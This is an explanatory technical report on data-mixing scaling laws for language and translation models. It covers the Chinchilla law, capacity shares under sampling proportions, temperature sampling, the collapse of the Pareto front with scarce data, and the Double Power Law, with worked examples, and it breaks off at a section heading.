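# Scaling laws that predict each task's loss from its data size and sampling proportion in mixed-data training

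## What the curves predict and how they are fitted

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a model will perform from quantities its developers choose in advance, chiefly the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Researchers derive the formula by fitting a curve to the results of finished training runs. The best-known scaling laws treat the training data as a single pool and predict one overall score for the model. But large models usually train on a mixture, such as several languages, several directions of translation, or web pages together with code and academic papers. The model then has a separate score on each component, and changing the mixture can improve one score while harming another. A mixture law is a scaling law that predicts these separate scores from the share of training each component receives.

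Training a large model on dozens of candidate mixtures to find the best one is too expensive. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to train small or medium models on a varied set of mixtures, fit a formula to their losses, and use the formula to choose the large model's mixture.

For example, a developer might train a language model with N = 1 billion parameters on D = 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 90% of them English and 10% Swahili. N is the model size and D is the training budget. Each language is a task, so the number of tasks, K, is 2. The sampling proportion p is 0.9 for English and 0.1 for Swahili.

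### Loss, unique data and repetition

The curves predict cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token. The task loss L is the average of these losses over held-out text from one task, and lower is better. At a loss of 2.5, the model typically gave that token a probability of about 8%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, or about 12 in this example.

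Losses on two languages are not directly comparable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the constants in their laws depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is tokenized, and a tokenizer may well split Swahili into smaller pieces than English. A mixture law compares Swahili loss under one mixture with Swahili loss under another.

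Now suppose the developer owns 99.9 billion distinct tokens of English but only 100 million of Swahili. This is the unique data, U. The training budget D counts every token the model processes, repeats included. Swahili's part of the budget is pD, or 2 billion tokens, so training has to go over the Swahili text many times:

r = pD/U = (0.1 × 20 billion) / 100 million = 20 repetitions

For English, r is 0.18, so no text repeats and most of it goes unused. These quantities are realistic, since Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, in experiments mixing English with 50 to 500 million tokens of Swahili.

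Whether increasing one task's share of the training data hurts the others can depend on whether it also reduces their number of tokens. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English. They first fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so English replaced some of the other languages' tokens. Loss on those languages held roughly steady until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, even a 60% share of English did not hurt the other languages.

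### The standard law for a single source

Kaplan and colleagues found that, when nothing else limits training, loss falls as a power of model size, N. Their exponent was 0.076, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. A pure power law approaches zero as N grows, but no model can predict text perfectly, because the preceding text often doesn't determine the next word. Later laws therefore add a constant, the irreducible loss, and the power law describes only the loss above it.

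The version most people now start from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It often goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test their conclusions:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should equal the inherent unpredictability of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five coefficients to more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters.

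In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the law to 240 runs reconstructed from a published plot and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. This report's calculation from those values gives the example model a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53. The coefficients apply to Hoffmann's text and tokenizer, so this only illustrates the arithmetic. Doubling the budget to 40 billion tokens lowers the loss to 2.45, and using ten times the parameters with the original budget lowers it to 2.33. No amount of data brings the 1-billion-parameter model below 2.17. A law's "irreducible" constant is the loss that its own variables cannot reduce, so a researcher who varied only D and held N at 1 billion would get 2.17 as that constant, although a larger model could go lower.

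The formula has two gaps when applied to mixtures. It omits the sampling proportion p, and it uses one symbol for both tokens processed and distinct tokens. These counts were equal in the runs used to fit the formula, because those runs used fewer tokens than the corpus held, but they differ by a factor of 20 for Swahili in the example.

The formula also has a weakness in the setting it was designed for, because it adds the effects of N and D as if they were independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction on a grid of 404 runs and found that raising N and D together lowers loss by more than the two separate gains would suggest. To account for this, they add an exponent k, giving L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, which reduces to the standard law when k is 1.

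### Why more Swahili can make Swahili worse

Suppose the developer raises Swahili from 10% to 50% and leaves everything else alone. Two things happen, and they work against each other.

Moving from a 90/10 mix of English and Swahili to 50/50 gives Swahili more of the learning signal. Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) explain in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* that drawing examples in fixed proportions amounts, on average, to minimising a sum of the task losses weighted by those proportions. At 90/10, an improvement in English counts nine times as much as an equal improvement in Swahili, whereas at 50/50 they count the same. Because the model has a finite number of parameters, it makes some of its gains in Swahili by giving up performance in English. Dai and Zheng call this capacity competition and describe it as specialised skills from different domains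 competing for limited room in the model.

The other effect is repetition. At 50%, r rises from 20 to 100, and the model starts to overfit. It memorises particular Swahili sentences, so its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new Swahili text levels off and then climbs.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Pareto Front of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* that English-to-Chinese translation, which had only 260,000 training examples, improved as its sampling share rose from 10% to 20%, then kept getting worse up to 90%. Directions with millions of examples kept improving as their share grew.

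Both effects also depend on model size. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) trained models of three sizes on a mixture that heavily repeated Yoruba, the scarcest language in their corpus. The smallest model showed no obvious overfitting, the middle one a little, and the largest a lot. Larger models have less competition between languages but memorise more easily. A mixture law for scarce data therefore needs a component that can make the loss rise again, or at least one that counts repeated tokens for less than fresh ones.

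### Fitting a law and testing it

The procedure varies little between studies. The researcher trains models on several mixtures, measures the loss on each task, and picks a formula. The researcher then searches for the coefficients that bring the formula's predictions closest to the measured losses, usually with a separate set for each task. Many studies measure closeness with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones, so a single outlier has less effect on the fit. Finally, the researcher tests the formula on runs left out of the fit. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 32 mixtures of code, books and web text, fitted candidate formulas to 24 of them, and tested the formulas on the other 8.

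How well a law predicts held-out runs matters more than how closely it fits the runs used to fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, built a synthetic case in which two versions of a power law both come within 1% of the best possible fitting error. At 300 times the range of the fitted runs, the two disagree by a factor of about 75 on the compute needed to reach a given loss. The mixture laws of Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, leave more room for this ambiguity because they have up to 5 + 4K coefficients for each task loss, where K is the number of domains. With eight domains that is 37, compared with five in the standard law. Readers often cannot check the fit themselves. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, found that they often leave out details needed to reproduce it.

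Two measures of error recur. R-squared compares the formula with the crudest possible guess, the average of the measured losses:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R-squared of 1 means a formula predicts perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than predicting the average loss. The score has no lower limit. On a weighted version of the measure, a formula that ignored differences between domains scored −40.7 on held-out data when Sedova and colleagues tried it on German. Mean relative error is the absolute difference between predicted and measured loss, divided by the measured loss and averaged over all runs as a percentage. Videau and colleagues use it under the name MAPE. They restrict R-squared to runs inside the fitted range because the test runs outside it are few and have similar losses, which makes the denominator of R-squared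 small and the score erratic.

Small percentage errors in predicted loss can be more serious than they look. By our calculation from the coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling the example's training data lowers its loss by only 3.1%, so a 1% error is about a third of the gain from doubling the data. The total loss also includes an irreducible part, and 1% of the total is about 3.5% of the reducible part.

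### Five kinds of prediction

"The law extrapolates" can mean at least five things. In the example they look like this.

| What is new | Symbol | In the fitted runs | In the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | p | 5% to 20% Swahili | 40% Swahili |
| Unique data | U | 100 million Swahili tokens | 500 million |
| Training budget | D | up to 20 billion tokens | 200 billion |
| Model size | N | up to 1 billion parameters | 10 billion |
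| Number of tasks | K | English and Swahili | Hausa and Amharic as well |

The loss on a new mixture is usually the easiest to predict. Ye and colleagues note that proportions must lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture means interpolating between those already fitted. This holds only if the fitted mixtures surround the new one. For example, Shukor and colleagues fitted on a grid in which every domain had at least 10% of the data, and a mixture with 2% Swahili would lie outside such a grid.

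Model size and budget have no upper limit, and errors grow when predictions go beyond the fitted range. On one of their two grids, Videau and colleagues found that the standard law had an R-squared of 0.992 and a mean relative error of 0.81% on held-out runs inside that range. The error was 0.83% for larger models, 1.44% for longer training and 5.17% for three runs that exceeded the range in both model size and training length. The extra exponent cut the 5.17% error to 0.70%, but it barely helped on the other grid (2.46% against 2.31%), so it does not yet reliably improve predictions far outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the standard law becomes less accurate as the gap in compute between fitted and predicted runs widens.

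When data is scarce, the rows of the table are no longer independent. Since r = pD/U, a tenfold larger training budget raises the Swahili repetitions from 20 to 200, so a test of longer training also tests heavy repetition. A fit made at small r gives little information about loss at 200 repetitions. New tasks are a different problem, because a law with a coefficient for each language's effect on every other has no coefficients for Hausa until someone trains on Hausa.

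### Temperature sampling and the trade-off frontier

Without a mixture law, developers of multilingual models mostly set proportions with a rule of thumb called temperature sampling. Let s be a language's natural share of the available text. Raise every s to the power 1/τ, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

p = s^(1/τ) / (sum of s^(1/τ) over all languages)

A temperature τ of 1 keeps the natural shares, and higher values make them more equal. Chung and colleagues list values from 1.43 to 3.33 in well-known models. In the example, Swahili's natural share is 0.1%. By our calculation, τ = 1.43 raises it to 0.8%, or 1.6 repetitions, and τ = 3.33 raises it to 11%, or 22 repetitions; the 90/10 mixture corresponds to τ of about 3.14. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) still uses this rule, with a temperature of 1.21 that lowers English's share from 94.3% to 89.7% in a mixture of eleven languages.

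Changing a single setting affects every language at once, and some get worse. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), raising it from 1.43 to 3.33 worsened perplexity on all four high-resource languages, in one case from 7.47 to 8.42, and improved it on the low-resource language from 3.55 to 3.22, so neither value is better for every language. In terms borrowed from economics, one mixture Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The mixtures that no other dominates form the Pareto front, or trade-off frontier.

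When every task has plenty of data, each choice of p gives a point on the Pareto front, where lowering the loss on one language raises it on another. When Swahili data is scarce, this trade-off ends once Swahili's share passes the lowest point of its loss curve. Beyond that point, a larger share raises both the Swahili and English losses, so the developer is worse off whichever language matters more. Chen and colleagues call this the collapse of the Pareto front. A mixture law that predicts both losses at every p would show where the front ends without a training run at each point.

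## Translation with abundant data: how a model's capacity is shared

To study competition for capacity, Fernandes and colleagues trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. They used enough text and trained for long enough that model size was the main obstacle to lower losses. Most of the models learned two tasks at once. One set translated from English into German and Chinese, another from English into German and French, and a third from German and Chinese into English. The first task's sampling proportion, p, took nine values: 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90, 95 and 100%.

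Each task out of English had 600 million sentence pairs, and each task into English had 1.2 billion. Models below 500 million parameters trained for 500,000 steps, and larger ones for 1 million. Each step used 500,000 tokens, so by our calculation the models trained on 250 or 500 billion tokens. Fernandes and colleagues measured each task's loss on 2,000 held-out sentences from the same web crawl and on 2,000 sentence pairs from news articles.

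### The law for one language pair

These models have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, had already studied models trained on a single language pair. They found that enlarging the decoder lowers the loss more than enlarging the encoder, so the total number of parameters does not settle the loss. If both parts grow in proportion, though, a simple law is enough:

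L = βN^(−α) + E

Here β is a multiplier, unlike the exponent of the same name in the standard law. This law omits the standard law's data term because the data is so plentiful. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted a more general version, with separate terms for encoder and decoder, to models in which only one of the two varied in size. The largest of these models had 1.8 billion parameters. They then used the fit to predict the losses of models in which both grew together, up to 3.1 billion parameters, with an R-squared of 0.998.

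Fernandes and colleagues therefore scaled the encoder and decoder together and fitted the simple law separately at each sampling proportion. A task has no training data when its proportion is 0, which leaves eight proportions with three coefficients each, or 24 coefficients per task. The multiplier β changed a great deal with p, while α and E hardly moved. They then refitted the law with one α and one E for each task:

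L = β(p) N^(−α) + E

This version needs only 10 coefficients per task (eight values of β, plus α and E) and fitted the losses almost as well. It implies that doubling the model's size divides a task's reducible loss (the part above E) by 2^α, whether the task makes up 5% of the training examples or 95%.

The evidence that α is constant is good but not very precise. All the separate estimates lay within two standard deviations of each other, but Fernandes and colleagues calculated those deviations by adding 1% random noise to every measured loss. This cautious choice makes the error bars wide, so a modest drift in the exponent could go undetected. For translation into English, they trained fewer model sizes and gave no error bars. The close fit of the 10-coefficient law is stronger evidence for a constant α.

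### The effective number of parameters

A larger β means a higher loss, but the value of β is hard to interpret. Fernandes and colleagues convert it into an effective number of parameters, N_eff, which is the size that a model trained on one task alone would need to match the multilingual model's loss on that task.

To find it, set the two losses equal. The multilingual model has N parameters and gives the task a proportion p, while the single-task model has N_eff parameters and a proportion of 1:

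β(p) N^(−α) + E = β(1) N_eff^(−α) + E

The constant E cancels. Dividing by β(1) and raising both sides to the power −1/α gives

N_eff = (β(1)/β(p))^(1/α) N

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.25 and that reducing a task's proportion from 100% to 50% raises β by 20%. Then N_eff is (1/1.2)^4 × N, or 0.48N, so a 1-billion-parameter model does as well on this task as a 480-million-parameter model trained only on that task.

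The ratio N_eff/N is the task's capacity share, f(p). It depends on the sampling proportion p but not on model size. This follows from the finding that α and E are the same at every p. If they varied with p, N would not drop out of the ratio. If the finding holds, a developer can measure f(p) on small models and apply it to large ones.

The capacity share is defined by matching losses, and nobody has counted which parameters serve which language. The shares of two tasks can add up to more than 1 because both tasks can use the same parameters. Some evidence from much simpler networks suggests that physical allocation follows a similar rule. *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) reports how many neurons were used for each of two tasks that small networks learned together. The ratio between the counts stayed constant, which led to the hypothesis that each task's allocation grows in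 proportion to the network.

### When capacity share equals sampling proportion

The simplest possibility is f(p) = p. A 1-billion-parameter model that draws 30% of its examples from English-to-German translation would then match a 300-million-parameter model trained only on that task. Putting pN in place of N in the single-task law gives

L = β(1) (pN)^(−α) + E = β(1) p^(−α) N^(−α) + E

The reducible loss is now a power law in the task's proportion p, with the same exponent as for model size. Halving p multiplies the task's reducible loss by 2^α, or 1.19 if α is 0.25, exactly as halving the model's size does. If a task's proportion falls from 50% to 5%, the model must be ten times larger to keep the same loss on that task.

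The formula also has a consequence for choosing mixtures. Suppose a developer wants to minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, where the weights w₁ and w₂ express how much each task matters, and suppose both tasks have the same α. By our calculation, the best mixture satisfies

p/(1 − p) = (w₁β₁/w₂β₂)^(1/(1+α))

where β₁ and β₂ are the two tasks' multipliers at a proportion of 1. N does not appear, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. If the exponents differ, N stays in the equation and the best mixture shifts as models grow.

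### Similar languages and the direction of translation

For translation out of English, Fernandes and colleagues found that f(p) was close to p over most of the range. The capacity shares were much the same whether German was paired with French or with Chinese, although many researchers had expected related languages to share a model more easily than unrelated ones. The shares also barely changed between the web and news test sets, though the coefficients of the loss law did change.

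Fernandes and colleagues' finding on similarity may apply only when data is plentiful, as it was in their experiments. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained models to translate from English into Spanish and one other language. With 15.2 million Spanish examples, it made little difference whether the other language was French, Czech, Russian or Chinese. With only 118,000, French helped Spanish more than the others did, provided the model was large enough, and Chinese helped less. A related language seems to be useful mainly as a substitute for missing data.

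The direction of translation mattered much more. When the models translated from German and Chinese into English, both tasks had capacity shares well above their sampling proportions. This may be because the tasks share a target language, so the decoder only has to learn to write English. It may also be because encoders share parameters between languages more easily than decoders do. Fernandes and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations because English was the only common target language in their experiments. Shaham and colleagues saw the same asymmetry. In their experiments on translation into English, training on other languages hurt only the smallest model, which had 11 million parameters.

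The advantage is less certain for translation with large language models. *Asymmetric Conflict and Synergy in Post-training for LLM-based Multilingual Machine Translation* (2025) recommends fine-tuning separate weights for each language when translating into English, and sharing weights within groups of languages when translating from English. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the capacity shares, but fine-tuning a model already trained on many languages differs from training one from scratch.

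### Small sampling proportions

The rule f(p) = p underestimates the effective capacity of tasks that make up a small part of the mixture. When German had 5% of the examples in the English-to-German-and-Chinese models, its effective capacity was more than three times what the rule predicts. In a 1-billion-parameter model, that means over 150 million effective parameters instead of 50 million. For translation into English, effective capacity was more than six times the prediction, or over 300 million parameters.

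For translation out of English, the extra capacity is only about a tenth of the model, so Fernandes and colleagues can describe these tasks as roughly neutral towards each other. But the extra capacity still makes a large difference to a task with a small sampling proportion. Cutting German's proportion from 100% to 5%, a factor of 20, cuts its effective capacity by a factor of less than 7. By our calculation, with an α of 0.25, the simple rule would overstate German's reducible loss at 5% by more than 30%. If the result extends to many tasks, one large model needs far less memory than a collection of small single-language models of the same quality.

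The estimates at 5% are also the least certain. When a task made up less than 10% of the examples, 1 million training steps did not cover its data even once, and the largest models were still undertrained on it, which disturbed the fit. Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a power law to each affected model's learning curve and used the loss it predicted at 2.5 million steps. This correction applied to only two models in each language combination, but they were among the largest models at the smallest proportions. Since it lowers their losses, it probably raises the estimated capacity share at 5%.

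### Predicting mixtures that nobody has trained

The 10-coefficient law has a separate β for each proportion in the experiment, so it cannot predict the loss at, say, 20%. To fill the gaps, Fernandes and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the capacity share:

f(p) = p + c₁ p^c₂ (1 − p)^c₃

The first term is the simple rule. The second is the extra capacity a task gains from training alongside another, and it vanishes when p is 0 or 1. The full law is then

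L = β(1) (f(p)N)^(−α) + E

It has six coefficients per task and applies to every value of p. To draw the trade-off frontier for a model of a given size, a developer varies p from 0 to 1, calculates the first task's capacity share as f(p) and the second task's from its own share function at 1 − p, and converts both shares to losses.

The predicted frontiers for English to German and Chinese ran almost exactly through the measured losses at several model sizes. This is a limited test because the agreement was shown in a plot, not measured as error on mixtures left out of the fit. Interpolating a smooth curve between eight proportions is also fairly easy, and even a straight line with one fitted coefficient, f(p) = 1 + c₁(p − 1), captured the frontier well.

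Developers have to refit the law for new data. *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) applied the single-pair form of the law to models without an encoder and found that it described their losses. However, coefficients fitted to one dataset did not match the losses on another.

Lower loss generally meant better translations. Fernandes and colleagues found an almost linear relationship between loss and ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human reference. They could predict the frontier for ChrF nearly as well as the one for loss. But Ghorbani and colleagues found that on test sentences originally written in the source language, loss kept falling as models grew, even after BLEU, a similar score based on words, had stopped improving.

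### More than two tasks

With two tasks, one proportion determines the other, so a two-task experiment cannot show whether a task's loss depends on how the rest of the mixture is divided. He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, object that a law based only on a language's own proportion assumes no transfer between languages. That is slightly too strong, since a capacity share above p is itself a benefit from the other task. But the law does assume that this benefit is the same whatever the other languages are.

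As a preliminary check, Fernandes and colleagues trained models of several sizes to translate from English into German, French and Chinese together. The laws they had fitted to two-task models predicted the three-task losses well. Shaham and colleagues tested more languages, dividing a fixed total of 15.2 million competing examples among one, four or fourteen languages. When models trained on the full Spanish dataset, the number of competing languages made little difference to performance on Spanish. Both results support the idea that a task's proportion matters more than the number of tasks it competes with, at least for translation with ample data.

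Adding tasks still raises each task's loss if it reduces that task's proportion. With K tasks in equal proportions, p is 1/K, and if f(p) = p, the reducible loss is β(1)K^α/N^α. The multilingual language-model law in *ATLAS* (2025) has a term of almost the same form, AK^φ/N^α, but the exponents on K and N can differ.

### The limits of abundant data

The law does not include unique data, U, even though some models repeated their data. By our calculation, a model trained on one task for 1 million steps processed over 800 tokens for every sentence pair it had, so it must have gone over the data many times. It made fewer than 20 passes, because 5% of the same budget did not cover the data once. With 600 million sentence pairs, that much repetition did no visible harm.

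Smaller datasets can change the results even before overfitting becomes obvious. Shaham and colleagues compared multilingual models with single-task models of the same size on a task with 15 million examples, which made up 20% of the training data. The multilingual model did much worse at 11 and 44 million parameters, equally well at 176 million, and better at 705 million. A capacity share below 1 at every size cannot produce this reversal, since it always puts the multilingual model behind. Probably, 15 million examples were too few for the largest single-task model, and data from other languages partly made up for the shortage.

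Because f(p) rises steadily with p, the law also predicts that a larger sampling proportion always lowers a task's loss. That prediction fails for Chen and colleagues' English-to-Chinese task, where data was scarce. It had less than a two-thousandth as many examples as each of Fernandes and colleagues' tasks.

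## The Double Power Law: adding an overfitting term

Chen and colleagues wanted to predict losses when one translation task has far less data than another. They first drew random subsets of 1 million and 260,000 sentence pairs from an English-to-Chinese dataset of 10 million. They then trained models on English-to-Chinese together with a second task, either English-to-French with 10 million pairs or English-to-German with 4.6 million, and varied the sampling proportions from 10% to 90%. The language and the test set stayed the same, so differences between the versions came from the amount of unique data, U.

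With all 10 million pairs, the Chinese translations kept improving as their share rose to 90%, instead of peaking at 20% as they did with 260,000 pairs.

Most of the results come from a model with 64 million parameters, trained for 100,000 steps of up to 20,000 tokens each. The total is at most 2 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the budget Fernandes and colleagues used. If we assume an average of 30 tokens per sentence pair, the 260,000 pairs contain 7.8 million tokens. A 10% share is then about 26 passes over the Chinese data, and a 90% share is about 230. With the full 10 million pairs, a 90% share is only 6 passes.

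### The collapse of the Pareto front

Chen and colleagues found that the Pareto front collapsed when they paired the scarce Chinese data with either French or German, and in models of 64, 102 and 317 million parameters. They also trained on 32 mixtures of French, German and Chinese. When Chinese was scarce and performance on German stayed constant, moving examples from French to Chinese first lowered the Chinese loss and then raised it.

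As Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues explain in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), a model that minimises the weighted sum of the task losses must lie on the Pareto front, because any model with a lower loss on every task would also have a lower sum. This would rule out the collapse if it applied to new text, but training on a fixed mixture minimises the sum only on the training text.

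They showed the difference by training models to translate English into French (40.9 million sentence pairs) and Romanian (610,320). The usual trade-off between the two languages appeared on the training text. It disappeared on test text, where a mixture with about 30% Romanian did best overall. When they replaced Romanian with German, which had 4.5 million pairs, the trade-off remained on test text as well. Its disappearance with Romanian therefore comes from overfitting, because competition for capacity would have affected the training losses too.

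Early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting, ends training when the loss on held-out text starts to rise. It works poorly here because the tasks share one model. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, point out that the scarce task starts to overfit while the plentiful one still has a lot to learn, so no stopping point suits both. Chen and colleagues evaluated their models every 5,000 steps and kept the version with the lowest average validation loss, but the front still collapsed.

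### Sharpness as an explanation

Chen and colleagues suggest that heavy sampling of a scarce task leads training to a "sharp" solution, where small changes in the model's parameters raise the loss steeply. The parameters that minimize the loss on the training text differ slightly from those that minimize it on new text. At a sharp solution, this difference may make the loss on new text much higher, whereas at a flat one it does little harm.

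They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. A larger trace means the loss curves upwards more steeply on average. The models translated English into German, which had plenty of data, and Hindi, which had 260,000 pairs. In the first decoder layer, the trace for Hindi was 30.5 when Hindi made up 90% of the examples, 15.7 at 50% and 9.6 at 10%. The trace also fell as Hindi's share fell in the three other layers they examined.

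This pattern fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence. It comes from three mixtures of one language pair. The trace for German also rose as Hindi's share grew, from 5.4 to 20.2 in the same layer, although the main problem when German's share was 10% was too little training. Hindi's trace was lowest at a 10% share, well below the share at which its loss is lowest, so sharpness cannot be used to locate the turning point.

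Later research gives more reason for caution. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, note that existing sharpness measures usually correlate only weakly with performance on new data. The trace also depends on how weights are scaled across layers. In many networks, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output unchanged but reduces the first layer's trace to a quarter. Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, tested a related measure, the greatest curvature in any direction, on GPT-2 language models with 124 million parameters. With AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, sharper models tended to have a smaller gap between training and test loss.

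The formula doesn't depend on any of this, since Chen and colleagues fitted it to measured losses.

### The formula

The Double Power Law adds an overfitting term to a term for capacity:

L = (kp)^(−α) + (U^γ + b)(qp)^β + M

The first term falls as the sampling proportion p rises, because more of the model's capacity goes to the task. It has the same form as the single power law of Fernandes and colleagues when a task's capacity share equals its sampling proportion. Model size does not appear in the term, so the coefficients include its effect. The constant k sets the term's overall size, and α controls how quickly it falls.

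The second term represents overfitting and rises with p. The exponent β controls how sharply it rises. If β is above 1, each extra percentage point of sampling adds more loss than the one before. The factor U^γ + b shrinks as the amount of data U grows, because γ is negative, so a task with enough data hardly overfits. The constant q scales the whole term.

M is a separate constant for each task and model size. It moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so it doesn't affect the best share. All the other coefficients are the same for every language. This strong assumption means that two languages with equal amounts of data have curves of the same shape, however different their grammar or script.

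*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) similarly separates the overfitting penalty of repeated tokens from their benefit to a language model. It does so after finding that earlier laws for repeated data underpredict the loss at high repetition counts.

### Fitting it in three steps

Chen and colleagues could have fitted all the coefficients at once. They chose to fit them in stages, using English-to-French and English-to-German.

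They first trained models on 10 million French pairs and 260,000 German pairs, with French's share running from 10% to 90%. They fitted the capacity term, including k and α, to the French losses alone. At this stage they left out the overfitting term because they considered 10 million pairs too many for it to matter.

Next they kept k and α fixed and fitted the overfitting term to the German losses from the same runs. This assumes that German would follow the French capacity curve if it had enough data, so any real difference between the two languages, other than a constant, ends up in the overfitting term. Because the German losses come from only one dataset size, 260,000 pairs, the fit can determine β and the overall strength of overfitting at that size, but not how overfitting depends on U.

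For the last step, they repeated the series with 1 million and 4.6 million German pairs. They held everything fixed except the data factor, found its value at each size, and fitted U^γ + b to the results. This assumes that more data weakens overfitting without changing β, which sets the shape of its curve. They fitted γ and b to only three dataset sizes, all German, so the fit hardly tests whether a power law is the right form.

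For the 64-million-parameter model, the result is

L = (0.07p)^(−0.20) + (U^(−0.33) − 0.50)(1.18p)^1.21 + M

Here p is a fraction and U is in millions of sentence pairs. The unit matters because of the constant b. Entering 260,000 in place of 0.26 makes the data factor negative, and the overfitting disappears from the prediction. Multiplying out the constants gives a simpler version:

L = 1.70 p^(−0.20) + 1.22 (U^(−0.33) − 0.50) p^1.21 + M

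M cannot be an irreducible loss here, although it resembles the one in other scaling laws. In a later experiment with 4.6 million German pairs and 260,000 Hindi pairs, Chen and colleagues measured a German loss of 1.41 when German had 95% of the examples. By our calculation, M must be about −0.43 for the formula to match that loss, but an irreducible loss measures the unpredictability of text, which cannot be negative. M is negative because it has to offset part of the capacity term, which is still 1.70 when a task has the whole training budget.

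The "overfitting" term also lowers the predicted loss for large datasets, because its data factor becomes negative above about 8.2 million pairs. At 10 million pairs, the effect is at most 0.04, which supports leaving the term out in the first step. At 100 million pairs and a 90% share, the term would lower the loss by 0.30, but the fit doesn't support that number because the largest German dataset had 4.6 million pairs. A developer could avoid the problem by treating a negative factor as zero.

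### Finding the best share

The loss is lowest where a small increase in p does as much harm through overfitting as it does good through capacity. To find this point, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

−αk^(−α) p^(−α−1) + βq^β (U^γ + b) p^(β−1) = 0

Solving for p gives

p* = [αk^(−α) / (βq^β (U^γ + b))]^(1/(α+β))

With the fitted values, this becomes

p* = [0.230 / (U^(−0.33) − 0.50)]^0.709

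For 260,000 pairs, U is 0.26 and U^(−0.33) is 1.56. The data factor is therefore 1.06, and p* is (0.230/1.06)^0.709, or 0.34. For 1 million pairs, the factor is 0.50 and p* is 0.58. As long as the factor is positive, the curve bends upwards everywhere, so p* is its only minimum.

The best share reaches 1 when the data factor equals 0.230, at about 2.6 million pairs. With more data than that, the loss keeps falling as the share p rises to 1. Between 2.6 and 8.2 million pairs, the overfitting term still raises the loss, but by less than the gain in capacity lowers it.

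The table gives our calculation of the predicted loss minus M at several shares.

| Sampling proportion | 260,000 pairs | 1 million | 4.6 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.78 | 2.74 | 2.71 | 2.70 |
| 20% | 2.53 | 2.44 | 2.37 | 2.34 |
| 30% | 2.47 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 2.16 |
| 40% | 2.47 | 2.25 | 2.09 | 2.03 |
| 60% | 2.58 | 2.21 | 1.95 | 1.86 |
| 80% | 2.77 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 2.88 | 2.28 | 1.85 | 1.70 |
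| Best share | 34% | 58% | no turning point | no turning point |

The amount of data makes little difference at a 10% share, where the four predictions lie within 0.09 of each other, but at 90% they are more than 1.1 apart.

The same numbers show the collapse of the Pareto front. Suppose a model trains on 260,000 Chinese pairs and 10 million French pairs. At 60% Chinese, the table gives a loss of 2.58 for Chinese and 2.03 for French. At 20% Chinese, both losses are lower, at 2.53 and 1.75. A developer who cares only about Chinese should choose 34% Chinese, and one who also cares about French should choose less, so no weighting of the two tasks justifies a share above 34%.

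The best share grows more slowly than the dataset. Going from 260,000 to 1 million pairs multiplies the data by 3.8 but the best share by only 1.7. At 30 tokens per pair, the best share amounts to about 87 passes over the smaller dataset and about 38 over the larger one, so the law does not set a fixed limit on repetitions. Sedova and colleagues also found that, for language models, the best number of repetitions depends on how much scarce data there is.

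### Comparison with observed turning points

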